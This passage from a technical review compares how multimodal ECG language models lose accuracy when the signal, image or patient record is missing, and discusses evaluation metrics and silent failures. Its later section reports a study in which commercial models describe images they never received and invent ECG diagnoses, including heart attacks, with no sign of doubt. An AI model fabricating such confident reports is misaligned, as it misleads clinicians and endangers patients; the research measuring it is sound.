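The best signal and image models always scored within half a point of each other. The choice of encoder mattered much more, with the four signal encoders scoring from 7.97 to 16.08 on PULSE's benchmark. The symbolic model probably led because it gave each ECG more space in the input. It normally kept at least 500 tokens per ECG, whereas the signal and image models compressed each ECG into a single vector. Its lead also grew with longer recordings.

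Similar scores could also mean that the models hardly used the ECG. Han and colleagues added noise to the test ECGs, and no average score changed by more than 0.13 points. They concluded that the language model gains little from the signal. But the noise was mild, with a standard deviation 5% of the signal's, and a doctor would read most ECGs the same way with or without it. Replacing each ECG with another patient's would be a better test. Until someone does that, the benchmark is weaker evidence of overlap than GEM's signal-only model, which classified most ECGs correctly.

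*HeartcareGPT*, by contrast, reports clear declines in performance when single-input variants replace the full model. However, HeartcareGPT's images come partly from hospital reports and its signals mainly from PTB-XL, so a variant with one input may also have had less varied training data. GEM differs because each of its images is a copy of a signal the model already has.

A clean ECG image and a full ten-second signal contain nearly the same information. Most of the accuracy that GEM loses without the image is therefore probably due to its learned dependence on having both inputs, rather than to missing information. The cause is harder to judge when the signal is missing, because the image may show only part of the trace.

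Text from the patient's record, by contrast, can contain information that the ECG does not. UniPACT's prompt includes values such as weight and temperature, which a program cannot calculate from the voltages. Removing the text therefore takes away evidence that a model trained on the ECG alone would also lack. The size of the effect still depends on the task, as it did for losing the ECG in Kuo and Tseng's intensive care study.

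### Measuring dependence in other multimodal models

The clearest evidence that dependence loss is a general problem comes from outside cardiology. In October 2026, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, compared models for text and images under three conditions. The first condition trains and tests a model on both inputs. The second trains and tests it on text alone, and the third trains it on both but removes every image from the test. If $F$ is the score, with the training inputs before the arrow and the test inputs after it, the two kinds of loss are

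$$\text{information loss} = F_{\text{both} \to \text{both}} - F_{\text{text} \to \text{text}},$$

$$\text{dependence loss} = F_{\text{text} \to \text{text}} - F_{\text{both} \to \text{text}}.$$

Sui and colleagues tested nine model designs on three tasks: spotting hateful memes, judging whether a picture supports a sentence, and classifying chest X-rays that came with a radiology report. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The text-only model had the same structure as the full one but received an empty input in place of the image during both training and testing.

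The text-only model beat the two-input model with its images removed in all 27 combinations. With both inputs, the two-input model did best in 26 combinations and tied with the text-only model in the other. Removing the images lowered its score by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. Averaging the published scores gives a dependence loss of about 3.3 points, or 70% of the total drop. For the X-ray task alone, the dependence loss was about 1.5 of 3.1 points.

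| Model design | Task | Both inputs | Text-only model | Images removed | Information loss | Dependence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Picture and sentence | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| BLIP-2 | Picture and sentence | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 | 4.21 | 6.87 |
| Concatenation | Chest X-ray | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| BLIP-2 | Chest X-ray | 81.74 | 79.38 | 78.00 | 2.36 | 1.38 |
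| Mean pooling | Chest X-ray | 78.00 | 77.97 | 74.30 | 0.03 | 3.67 |

The mean-pooling model, which averages its text and image vectors, most resembles the ECG case. Adding images to its training barely improved its performance, but removing them afterwards lowered it by 3.7 points. BLIP-2 is closest to GEM in structure because it connects an image encoder to a language model, though here it used a classifier instead of writing answers.

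Sui and colleagues also tested a cross-attention model (one whose layers let text and image vectors directly influence each other) with the text removed instead of the images. On the X-ray task, performance fell by 11.0 points, 9.3 of which came from information loss. The radiology report contains an expert's reading of the X-ray, so an image-only model is at a disadvantage. Missing evidence may also account for most of the drop when a model loses patient-record text.

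#### The geometric account

To find where the dependence arises, Sui and colleagues compared the weights of the models trained on both inputs with those of the text-only models. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, which they factorised as $W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The first $k$ columns of $V$ are the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly. The angles $\theta_i$ between the two models' sets of directions follow from

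$$\cos \theta_i = \sigma_i\big(V_{\text{both},k}^{\top} V_{\text{text},k}\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of zero means that the two layers respond to a common direction.

The angles were generally larger in the layers that mix text and image than in the final classifier. In the cross-attention model with the 20-point loss, the average angle was 16° in one mixing layer and about 2° in the classifier. Across the 27 combinations, larger angles went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences in scale between model families. The correlation overstates the evidence about dependence because it uses the total loss, which includes the part due to missing information. It also can't show that the rotated directions caused the loss.

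The proposed remedy tests the causal claim more directly. Geodesic Unlearning changes one layer of a trained model, turning its main input directions part of the way towards those of the text-only model. It chooses the layer by combining the size of the angle with a measure of how far the layer's output leans towards the wrong class in cases the model gets wrong. The new matrix is

$$W' = R + U_k \Sigma_k V(\eta)^{\top},$$

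where $R$ is the part of the original matrix outside the main $k$ directions, and $\eta$ sets how far the directions turn. Sui and colleagues used eight directions and turned each one by 75% of its angle.

In cross-attention models tested without images, the edit raised F1 from 66.35 to 74.41 on pictures and sentences, from 57.63 to 60.88 on memes and from 80.00 to 81.41 on X-rays. On pictures and sentences, the gain recovered about half of the dependence loss, and the score with both inputs fell by only 0.11.

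In one control, moving the same directions along a straight line and then correcting them to keep them at right angles gave only 66.84 on pictures and sentences. This is puzzling because, at the strength used, the formulas for the two paths differ by at most about 4° in any direction, which seems too little to explain a gap of 7.6 points.

The edit also barely changed BLIP-2's F1 without images on pictures and sentences, which went from 70.64 to 70.65. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence in such models is spread over many layers. GEM may have the same problem, because every attention layer of its language model can mix signal, image and text.

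Retraining worked better. Sui and colleagues trained models from scratch on a loss that included both the complete input and the input without its image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

When the images were missing from the picture-and-sentence data, the edit raised the cross-attention model's score to 79.92 and BLIP-2's to 75.05. It lowered their scores by 0.94 and 0.53 points when both inputs were present. The edit recovered about 88% of the dependence loss in the cross-attention model and 64% in BLIP-2. It needs a matching text-only model as its reference, which reduces the time it saves. Including the time to train that reference, the edit took 17% less time than retraining for the cross-attention model and 7% less for BLIP-2.

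## What is lost when the signal, the image or the text is removed

Removing an input from a trained model shows how much performance drops without it, but splitting that drop into information loss and dependence loss also requires a single-input baseline. UniPACT, which combines an ECG signal with text from the patient's record, appears to be the only ECG language model with all the published figures needed for this calculation. GEM and ECG-R1 have removal results but no matching baseline, so their losses are harder to interpret.

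### UniPACT without its ECG or its patient record

Tang and colleagues tested UniPACT on MDS-ED, a benchmark of emergency department patients from MIMIC-IV. It has 1,443 prediction targets in four groups: 1,428 diagnoses, six kinds of deterioration, two targets for intensive care admission and seven for death. The overall score is the ROC-AUC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four groups, so the two intensive care targets count as much as all 1,428 diagnoses together.

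The full model scored 89.37 with the ECG and 53.42 without it. A version trained on patient records alone scored 80.83. The information loss (full model minus records-only version) is therefore 8.54 points, and the dependence loss (records-only version minus full model without the ECG) is 27.41 points.

| Group | Full model | Trained on records alone | Full model without the ECG | Information loss | Dependence loss |
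|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83.98 | 69.97 | 50.38 | 14.01 | 19.59 |
| Deterioration | 91.17 | 87.36 | 54.27 | 3.81 | 33.09 |
| Intensive care | 90.50 | 82.62 | 54.43 | 7.88 | 28.19 |
| Death | 91.82 | 83.37 | 54.60 | 8.45 | 28.77 |
| Mean | 89.37 | 80.83 | 53.42 | 8.54 | 27.41 |

About three quarters of the total drop is dependence loss. The imbalance is greatest for deterioration, where the ECG adds less than four points to the records-only score, but removing it lowers UniPACT's score by 37. Without an ECG, UniPACT did little better than chance, even though its prompt still contained the age, temperature, pulse and other values from which the records-only version reached 80.83. A hospital with both versions would get far better results by using the records-only one for patients without an ECG.

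The result is very different when the patient record is missing. The full model scored 78.04 without the record, while a version trained on the ECG alone scored 73.13. The information loss is 16.24 points and the dependence loss is −4.91 points. The dependence loss is negative in all four groups, from −0.52 for death to −7.06 for intensive care.

A negative dependence loss shows that the baseline was too weak. The full model scored 78.04 with no more evidence than the ECG-only version, so the ECG can support a score above 73.13. The information lost with the record therefore accounts for at most 11.33 points, the entire drop. Training with the records may have helped UniPACT learn to use the ECG, perhaps because they explained differences between patients that would otherwise have obscured the ECG's effect.

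The records-only baseline could be too weak in the same way, in which case the dependence loss from a missing ECG would be even larger than 27.41 points. Scores can also vary between training runs, and the published figures include no estimate of this variation. The "±" values beside UniPACT's mean scores match the spread across the four groups of targets. Chance might explain part of a five-point difference, but it almost certainly does not explain a difference of 27 points.

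UniPACT thus depends more on the ECG than on the record, although the ECG carries less of the evidence. One possible reason is that removing the record leaves ordinary instructions and a question, which a language model can handle from its earlier training. Removing the ECG, by contrast, takes away the block that came first in the sequence during training.

### Whether the removal tests involved retraining

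Tang and colleagues do not state outright whether they retrained UniPACT for each removal test, but the scores strongly suggest that they did not. Retraining without the ECG would have produced a records-only model, and the one they had already trained scored 80.83. UniPACT scored 53.42 without the ECG, which makes sense only if they removed the ECG from a model trained with it. The two ECG-only scores, 78.04 and 73.13, also differ, though by less.

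They also removed parts of the record while keeping the ECG.

| Removed from the input | Number of values | Mean score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index, weight and height | 3 | 83.10 | 6.27 |
| Age, ethnicity and sex | 3 | 79.44 | 9.93 |
| Vital signs | 7 | 77.07 | 12.30 |
| The whole record | 13 | 78.04 | 11.33 |

Tang and colleagues call this "graceful degradation" and argue that UniPACT re-weights the information that remains. Their evidence is that the model without vital signs still beats the version trained on the ECG alone. However, it does slightly worse than the full model given no record at all, by 0.9 to 1.0 points in every group. Without the vital signs, the patient's age, sex, weight and height did not help UniPACT and may have made its predictions worse. A model that compensated well would do at least as well with those values as without them.

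The phrase also refers only to parts of the record, not to a missing ECG, which lowered the diagnosis score to 50.38. UniPACT can handle a partly complete record but not a missing ECG, and both are common in emergency care.

### How Jin and colleagues score a written report

UniPACT produces yes-or-no answers, so its errors are easy to count. GEM and ECG-R1 generate full reports, which can give the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons or list it among false ones. Jin and colleagues therefore used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, to score each report on seven measures. They used the 2,381 test cases that Lan and colleagues had assembled for GEM.

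| Measure | What the grader looks for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | Diagnoses that are correct and supported by ECG findings | Percentage of diagnoses |
| Analysis completeness | Key features, such as rhythm and PR interval, that the report describes correctly | One point per feature |
| Analysis relevance | Findings that support the diagnosis | Up to two points per finding |
| Lead evidence validity | Correct evidence from the leads that matter for the diagnosis | Up to two points per lead or group of leads |
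| ECG feature grounding | References to actual ECG features instead of general terms | 0, 50, 80 or 100 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | Logical steps from findings to diagnosis | 0, 50, 80 or 100 |
| Clinical diagnostic fidelity | A structured approach like a clinician's | 0, 50, 80 or 100 |

Diagnosis accuracy is the share of individual diagnoses counted as correct, not the share of patients whose report is right. The grader divides each report into separate diagnoses and gives each one 0, 1 or 2 points. A score of 1 or 2 counts as correct, so a mostly correct diagnosis without key details counts as much as a fully supported one.

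A report's score can depend heavily on how the grader divides it into items. Jin and colleagues describe a model that correctly reported early atrial beats and slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles. It also reported an old heart attack, poor blood supply to the side wall of the heart and disease of the left main coronary artery, none of which the reference supported. DeepSeek divided the report into four items and credited one, for an accuracy of 25%. GPT-4o, the grader in the original GEM work, grouped the findings into two items and credited both, for 100%. DeepSeek's stricter method seems better suited to clinical use, since three false diagnoses of heart disease could lead to unnecessary treatment.

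Jin and colleagues tested whether the results depended on DeepSeek by having a different language model, GLM-5, regrade the reports, but only those written with complete inputs.

| Measure | GEM, DeepSeek | ECG-R1, DeepSeek | GEM, GLM-5 | ECG-R1, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 74.70 | 80.29 | 78.99 | 83.29 |
| Analysis completeness | 4.25 | 6.51 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Analysis relevance | 3.79 | 4.74 | 4.60 | 4.87 |
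| Lead evidence validity | 4.41 | 5.81 | 4.87 | 4.66 |
| ECG feature grounding | 65.34 | 80.57 | 74.23 | 86.96 |
| Evidence-based reasoning | 63.15 | 79.08 | 69.17 | 81.02 |
| Clinical diagnostic fidelity | 62.90 | 84.20 | 71.25 | 88.90 |

ECG-R1's advantage in diagnosis accuracy is fairly stable, at 5.6 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 4.3 with GLM-5. The measures that count individual findings vary much more between judges. With GLM-5, ECG-R1's advantage in completeness nearly disappears, and GEM scores higher on lead evidence. This may be because DeepSeek favours text in its own style, as it also wrote the reports used to train ECG-R1.

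Four cardiologists also rated 100 cases from each model. They gave GEM 3.89 out of 5 and ECG-R1 4.34 for freedom from medical errors. They rated the models' ordinary reports, so the scores don't show how a doctor would judge a report written from one input.

### GEM and ECG-R1 with one input removed

Jin and colleagues then removed either the signal or the image and repeated the DeepSeek grading on the same 2,381 cases. GEM's scores fell most when the image was removed. In relative terms, its diagnosis accuracy fell by 28.0% and its analysis relevance by 44.9%. Given GEM's scores with both inputs, this implies that accuracy fell from 74.70 to about 53.8 and relevance from 3.79 points per report to about 2.1.

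| Model | Input | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Signal and image | 74.70 |
| GEM | Signal only | About 53.8 |
| ECG-R1 | Signal and image | 80.29 |
| ECG-R1 | Signal only | 77.91 |
| PULSE | Image only, as designed | 66.13 |

Without its image, GEM was less accurate than PULSE, which never receives a signal. ECG-R1, which was trained with inputs removed at random, lost only 2.4 points. It lost proportionally less than GEM whichever input was missing, and it was more accurate with one input than GEM was with both.

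Relevance is scored as a total, so a shorter report with fewer findings gets a lower score even if all of them are sound. The 44.9% fall in relevance therefore does not mean that nearly half of GEM's remaining explanations were irrelevant. The drop in diagnosis accuracy is easier to interpret because accuracy is a percentage, although a model can also keep its accuracy higher by proposing fewer diagnoses.

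GEM has a signal-only baseline only for the abnormality detection tests, where the image made little difference, and not for this task. ECG-R1 provides a rough substitute. Both models use the ECG-CoCa encoder with its weights fixed. ECG-R1 reached 77.91, so the encoder's output contains enough information for a language model to reach that score, but GEM reached only about 53.8 with the same output.

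ECG-R1's 77.91 is not a fair baseline for GEM without adjustment, because ECG-R1 has a different language model and better training reports. Jin and colleagues also trained ECG-R1's design on GEM's reports for the same ECGs. With both inputs, that version scored 74.32, almost the same as GEM, while training on ECG-R1's reports raised the score to 79.33. If ECG-R1's reports also add about five points when only the signal is available, a model trained on GEM's reports should score about 73 from the signal alone. Information loss would then account for about 2 of GEM's 21 lost points and dependence loss for about 19. This estimate is crude, but dependence loss would still be the larger part even if the adjustment were off by several points.

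The test's design limits how far these results apply to a clinic. The image-only test used clean plots drawn from the same signals, and the creases, shadows and handwriting on real printouts could lower accuracy further. All the removal results come from one set of 2,381 cases, and DeepSeek was the only grader.

ECG-R1's developers ran the comparison, which gave them an interest in showing GEM's weaknesses. But two of them, Xiang Lan and Shenda Hong, also helped build GEM, so careless or incorrect use of it is less likely than in a comparison by an unrelated group.

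It is also unclear what GEM received in place of the missing image. The image block could have been absent, or the program could have encoded a blank picture, and the size of the loss may depend on which of these happened.

### Agreement between signal-only and image-only reports

A reliable model should reach the same conclusions from the signal and the image of one ECG. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each model write one report from the signal alone and another from the image alone, then measured how similar the two reports were.

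BLEU-4 measures overlap in short runs of words. If $p_n$ is the share of runs of $n$ words in one text that also appear in the other, then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. The SBERT score uses a separate network, BGE-M3, to turn each report into one vector that reflects its meaning. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 1 means that they point in the same direction.

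| Measure | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| SBERT score | 0.92 | 0.97 |

ECG-R1's reports are clearly more alike, but similar wording does not guarantee the same diagnosis. Suppose one report contains "the PR interval is normal and there is no evidence of acute ischaemia", and the other has "clear" instead of "no". The reports then disagree on whether the patient has acute ischaemia, a lack of blood supply that may need emergency treatment. Twelve of the thirteen words still match, so ROUGE-L is 0.92. For BLEU-4, the four shares are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, which give 0.76. Both scores are higher than ECG-R1's averages.

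Fixed templates make this problem worse. ECG-R1 goes through the same six steps in every report, then adds a summary and a diagnosis. Its training reports also rule out conditions explicitly, so many reports are likely to contain the same negative statements. Two reports on different patients could therefore share much of their text. GEM's training reports followed no such protocol, which may partly explain its lower word overlap.

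The version of ECG-R1 trained without removing inputs produced two reports that agreed more closely than GEM's, with a BLEU-4 of 0.54 compared with 0.33. However, ECG-R1's accuracy from the signal alone was only 36.77, compared with about 53.8 for GEM. The SBERT score was 0.92 for both models, so it did not reflect this gap in accuracy. Any two ECG reports cover much the same subjects, so their vectors may be close together whatever the diagnosis.

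A comparison of reports on different patients would show how much of the agreement comes from the template. It would be more useful still to compare the diagnoses directly. If $A$ is the set of diagnoses in the signal-only report and $B$ the set in the image-only report, their overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one report diagnoses atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack, and the other only atrial fibrillation, the overlap is 0.5. Jin and colleagues already used this formula in training to compare ECG-R1's diagnoses with the correct ones, and ECG-R1 puts its final diagnoses in a separate block, so applying it to pairs of reports would take little extra work. High overlap would not show that the diagnoses were right, since a model that labelled every ECG normal would also have perfect overlap.

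### Small losses in models that make little use of the ECG

A model can also lose little without an ECG because it never learned to use one. ELF, a model that answers questions about ECG signals, provides the clearest evidence of this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free ECG-Language Models*, built it without a signal encoder. In its basic form, ELF puts the voltages from all twelve leads into one long list $x$ and turns them into a single vector,

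$$z = Wx + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. For five seconds sampled 250 times a second, this step reduces 15,000 voltages to one vector among the words of the question.

An early version of the paper describes tests that left out the ECG or replaced it with zeros. Accuracy was the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. On ECG-Chat's instruction data, ELF scored 14.55 with the ECG, 13.95 with zeros and 13.74 with the question alone. Although ELF was trained with ECGs, it lost less than one point without them.

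On PTB-XL ECG-QA, a set of questions about the PTB-XL recordings, a baseline trained on the questions alone scored 30.05, compared with 31.43 for the model trained and tested with ECGs. By this measure, the ECGs added only 1.38 points. Many of the questions ask for a yes or no or offer a choice of answers, and Han and colleagues warn that a model can score well by always giving the most common answer.

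This accuracy score is a poor measure of ECG reading, because it can shift by seven points even when a model has not been trained to read ECGs. The model trained on questions alone scored 30.05 without ECGs in the test and 37.09 with them, the highest of these scores. No ECG had passed through $W$ during training, so $W$ had presumably learned nothing about ECGs. The extra vector may have changed the style or balance of the answers in a way that happened to match more references.

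In the early version, the researchers concluded that current ECG language models make no meaningful use of the signal. Their later results support only a narrower conclusion. These results came from Patch ELF, a variant that cuts the signal into short pieces and gives the language model 50 vectors instead of one. They tested it on ECG-QA-CoT, which adds reasoning written by GPT-4o to the PTB-XL questions.

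| Input in place of the ECG | Accuracy | BLEU-4 against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real ECG) | 58.55 | 28.52 |
| Question only | 39.94 | 8.20 |
| Zeros | 39.78 | 8.72 |
| Noise | 37.84 | 15.61 |

The ECG clearly matters here, since removing it lowers the score by 18.6 points. This test has no baseline trained on the questions alone, so the drop cannot be split into information loss and dependence loss. A score of 39.94 without an ECG is high for this test set. Han and colleagues list eight results for versions of OpenTSLM, a language model for medical time series, and seven are lower even though those models received the ECG.

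The small losses in the early tests may have come from the way ELF was built and trained, as well as from the questions. With the same language model as in the table, the basic one-vector ELF scored 42.25, only slightly more than Patch ELF without any ECG. Patch ELF scored 40.32 when the researchers trained it at the learning rate used in the early tests, a tenth of the usual rate. Another variant scored 37.16 after one pass through the training data and 55.18 after ten. A model seems to score about 40 on this test before it has learned to use the ECG, so removing the ECG at that stage would barely lower its score.

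The noise results also support the earlier doubts about text similarity. Compared with no ECG, noise nearly doubled ELF's BLEU-4, which measures how closely the wording of its answers matches the references, but lowered its accuracy by two points. The noise may have produced vectors close enough to those of real ECGs to bring back the usual phrasing.

Replacing a missing ECG with zeros can also mislead a model, because zeros produce a flat line, which on a real ECG would mean that the electrodes had detected no electrical activity in the heart. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the PTB-XL questions fell from 24.53 to 14.69 when a plot of flat lines replaced the real image. Han and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model responds to the ECG image. But some of its wrong answers may have correctly described the flat lines, so the drop does not measure the effect of a missing image. The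 same replacement lowered OpenTSLM's accuracy by 2.7 points and that of an image model based on CLIP by 3.2 points.

Patch ELF's accuracy differed by only 0.16 points between replacing the ECG with zeros and removing it, so the choice of replacement may matter little for some models. GEM is much larger and its image block contains many vectors, so a blank picture may still affect it differently from a missing one.

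### Accuracy and fairness when several inputs may be missing

An average score can hide larger losses in some groups of patients. Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, looked for such differences in a multimodal clinical classifier. They predicted intensive care admission within 24 hours from the ECG, recorded events and vital signs in data from MDS-ED, the benchmark used for UniPACT. Their other dataset, MIMIC-Eye, has seven inputs, including chest X-rays, and they used it to predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted to hospital.

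The classifier works entirely from text. PULSE describes the ECG, another model describes the X-ray, and a template turns the remaining data into sentences. A medical text encoder converts each description into a vector, and a small network combines the vectors to make the prediction. Any ECG finding that PULSE leaves out therefore never reaches the classifier. This may be one reason the ECG alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.618 for intensive care admission, compared with 0.719 for the ECG-only version of UniPACT, which receives the signal itself. The two studies used different samples, so the comparison is only approximate.

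To simulate missing inputs, Sampath and colleagues hid each input of each patient at random with probability $p$. Accuracy fell on both datasets, even at rates that appear to be 0.1 and 0.2. Low rates affect more patients than they may suggest. With $m$ inputs, the chance that a patient lacks at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

If each input is missing independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of MIMIC-Eye's seven inputs is missing is 52% when $p = 0.1$ and 79% when $p = 0.2$. For the three inputs of the intensive care task, the chances are 27% and 49%.

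The study also reports that fairness declined consistently as more inputs went missing. It uses two measures, each calculated by sex and by race (white or non-white). Demographic parity compares how often the model predicts admission in each group. The true positive rate is the share of admitted patients whose admission the model predicted. A decline in this rate does not by itself show a decline in fairness, because if it falls equally in both groups, the model becomes less accurate for everyone but the gap between the groups stays the same.

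The results for models trained on one input show why the size of the gap also needs care.

| Task and only input | ROC-AUC | True positive rate, white patients | True positive rate, non-white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, vital signs | 0.799 | 69.4% | 56.5% |
| Intensive care, events | 0.614 | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Intensive care, ECG | 0.618 | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Hospital admission, chest X-ray | 0.513 | 99.9% | 100% |

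Among patients who needed intensive care, the vital signs model missed a larger share of non-white patients than white patients, a gap of 12.9 percentage points. The ECG model had a gap of only 2.2 points, but it missed about nine in ten of these patients in both groups. The X-ray model had almost no gap because it predicted admission for nearly everyone. Losing the vital signs could therefore make a model look fairer while making it much less useful for both groups.

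Removing inputs at random also misses the unfairness that could arise when some groups of patients lack inputs more often than others. Sampath and colleagues gave every patient the same chance of losing an input, but they note that some patients lack tests because of cost or limited access to specialised care. If one group is less likely to have an ECG, a model that depends on the ECG will make more errors in that group, even if it is equally accurate across groups when inputs are complete.

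## Confident answers when the input is absent

A fall in average accuracy doesn't show whether anyone would notice the extra errors. Suppose two models each misread ten more ECGs in every hundred when the image is missing. One marks those ten reports as uncertain, so a doctor can check them, while the other writes them in the same style as all its other reports, giving a doctor no reason to look again. None of the seven measures that Jin and colleagues used for GEM and ECG-R1 records whether a report mentions the missing input or expresses doubt, so the scores can't distinguish between two such models.

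### Loud and silent failures

Bui and colleagues developed a way to separate them for a model that uses an echocardiogram and an ECG to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. An ejection fraction of 40% or less is the cut-off for one type of heart failure, so a patient's referral can depend on whether the estimate is above 40%.

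If $y$ is the measured ejection fraction, $f$ is the model's estimate and $\delta$ is a tolerance, each estimate falls into one of three classes:

- *correct*: $f$ and $y$ are on the same side of 40%, and $|f - y| \le \delta$;
- *imprecise*: they are on the same side, but $|f - y| > \delta$;
- *critical*: they are on opposite sides.

The average error does not show which errors affect decisions. An estimate of 80% for a patient at 60% is 20 points off but changes no decision, while an estimate of 41% for a patient at 39% is two points off but misses a case of heart failure.

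Bui and colleagues then consider patients whom the model places on the correct side of the 40% threshold when it has both inputs, but on the wrong side when one is missing. A failure is *loud* if the wrong estimate $f$ is close to the threshold, $|f - 40| < \kappa$, because a monitor can send borderline estimates to a doctor. It is *silent* if $|f - 40| \ge \kappa$, because the estimate looks like a clear result.

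Take a patient with a measured ejection fraction of 30%, and set both $\delta$ and $\kappa$ to 5 points for illustration.

| Inputs | Possible estimate | Error in points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 33% | 3 | Correct |
| ECG only | 38% | 8 | Imprecise |
| ECG only | 43% | 13 | Critical and loud |
| ECG only | 57% | 27 | Critical and silent |

An estimate of 57% makes the patient's heart appear normal, so a clinic that has not done an echocardiogram would have little reason to arrange one.

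### Planted data and real patients

The only published rates of silent failure from this method come from synthetic data. Bui and colleagues generated artificial echocardiogram and ECG features. The echocardiogram carried most of the information except in about 18% of cases, where the ECG had to supply it. They trained a linear model on both inputs, then masked each input in turn, and repeated the experiment with 12 random seeds. Masking the echocardiogram raised the average error by 5.5 points, and masking the ECG raised it by 1.8. The share of the resulting failures that were silent was nearly the same for both, at 0.31 for the echocardiogram and 0.32 for the ECG, and which was higher varied from seed to seed.

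Losing the echocardiogram probably moves more patients across the threshold, so the same share would mean more silent failures. The share also depends on $\kappa$, since a narrower band around 40% leaves more errors outside it. Bui and colleagues call the test circular by construction. It confirms that their software can recover a pattern they planted, and the 0.31 does not estimate what happens in a hospital.

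The study's published results for real patients are so far only averages from one run on 245 MIMIC-IV test cases. The program replaced the missing input's features with zeros and did not retrain the model.

| Inputs | Average error in points | ROC-AUC for 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 | 0.750 |

These averages suggest that a model can fail silently. Without the ECG, the average error rose by almost half while the ROC-AUC hardly changed. The ROC-AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so the model still ranked them about as well as before, but its estimates had shifted or changed scale. A general shift would move many patients' estimates across 40%, some of them far past it.

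The size of the errors also suggests a shift. If ejection fractions were spread evenly between 20% and 70%, guessing 50% for every patient would be wrong by 13 points on average, a smaller average error than the model had with either input missing. Results for individual patients would settle whether there was a shift, and Bui and colleagues say producing them needs little computing.

### Distance from the threshold and confidence

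Distance from 40% is only a stand-in for confidence, because the model gives one number with no range around it. Suppose that it also gave a standard deviation $s$ for its likely error. With normally distributed errors, the probability that the patient is at or below the threshold would be

$$P(y \le 40) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{40 - f}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an estimate of 55%, this probability is 0.1% if $s = 5$ and 23% if $s = 20$. The distance from the threshold is 15 points both times, so a monitor that uses distance would pass both patients as clear results. Losing an input should increase $s$, and a bare estimate can't show that it has. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a calibrated probability as a better signal.

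A distance monitor also flags accurate estimates near 40%, so a wider band catches more errors but gives doctors more correct results to recheck.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Researchers can't measure a model's confidence in a written report as distance from a threshold, so they look for expressions of doubt in the text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a mirage if it describes an image the model never received and gives no sign of uncertainty. They distinguish this from the usual kind of hallucination, in which a model invents a detail about an input it did receive.

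The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to licence plates. Each question asks about an image that is not provided. An answer counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images they were not given) more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report under the standard headings. Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke on a brain scan and named the artery involved.

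Mirages became more common when the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts often do. Most of the models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Developers use such instructions because they tend to improve accuracy when the image is present. ECG prompts that require evidence from particular leads might have the same side effect, though no one seems to have tested this.

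The rates are approximate because each category has only ten questions, so a rate of 60% for one model in one category has a standard error of about 15 points. The judge's rule can also misclassify answers. It would count a refusal to give medical advice as a mirage if the refusal didn't mention the image, and it would not count an invented report that contained one expression of doubt.

Asadi and colleagues found that the same models detected a missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through an API, the connection that other software uses. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" raised the mirage rates in the chat interfaces to similar levels. Hospital software would normally use an API and might well send an attachment count with each request.

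### Diagnoses from an absent ECG

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe an ECG and give a final diagnosis. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none. "Normal" and answers with no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but abnormal diagnoses together outnumbered them. Common abnormal diagnoses included ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The diagnosis varied across identical prompts, but a doctor who receives a single report would not see that variation.

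The false attachment count makes this a harder test than a forgotten upload, but the situation does resemble a failed transfer, in which software registers a file that never arrives.

Asadi and colleagues stress the danger of alarming diagnoses, but an invented normal result may be more dangerous for a patient with chest pain. Doctors will usually look at the trace before treating a heart attack and discover that it is missing, but they have less reason to open the file when the report is normal.

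An invented report can also be right by luck, as when it describes a normal ECG and the patient's ECG is in fact normal. A mirage rate counts these correct reports too, so it differs from the rate of silent failures, which include only wrong answers. To estimate the rate of silent failures, researchers would have to hide real patients' ECGs from the model and compare its invented reports with the true diagnoses.

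### Accuracy from the question alone

Mirages can also inflate test scores, because many questions about images give away part of the answer. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

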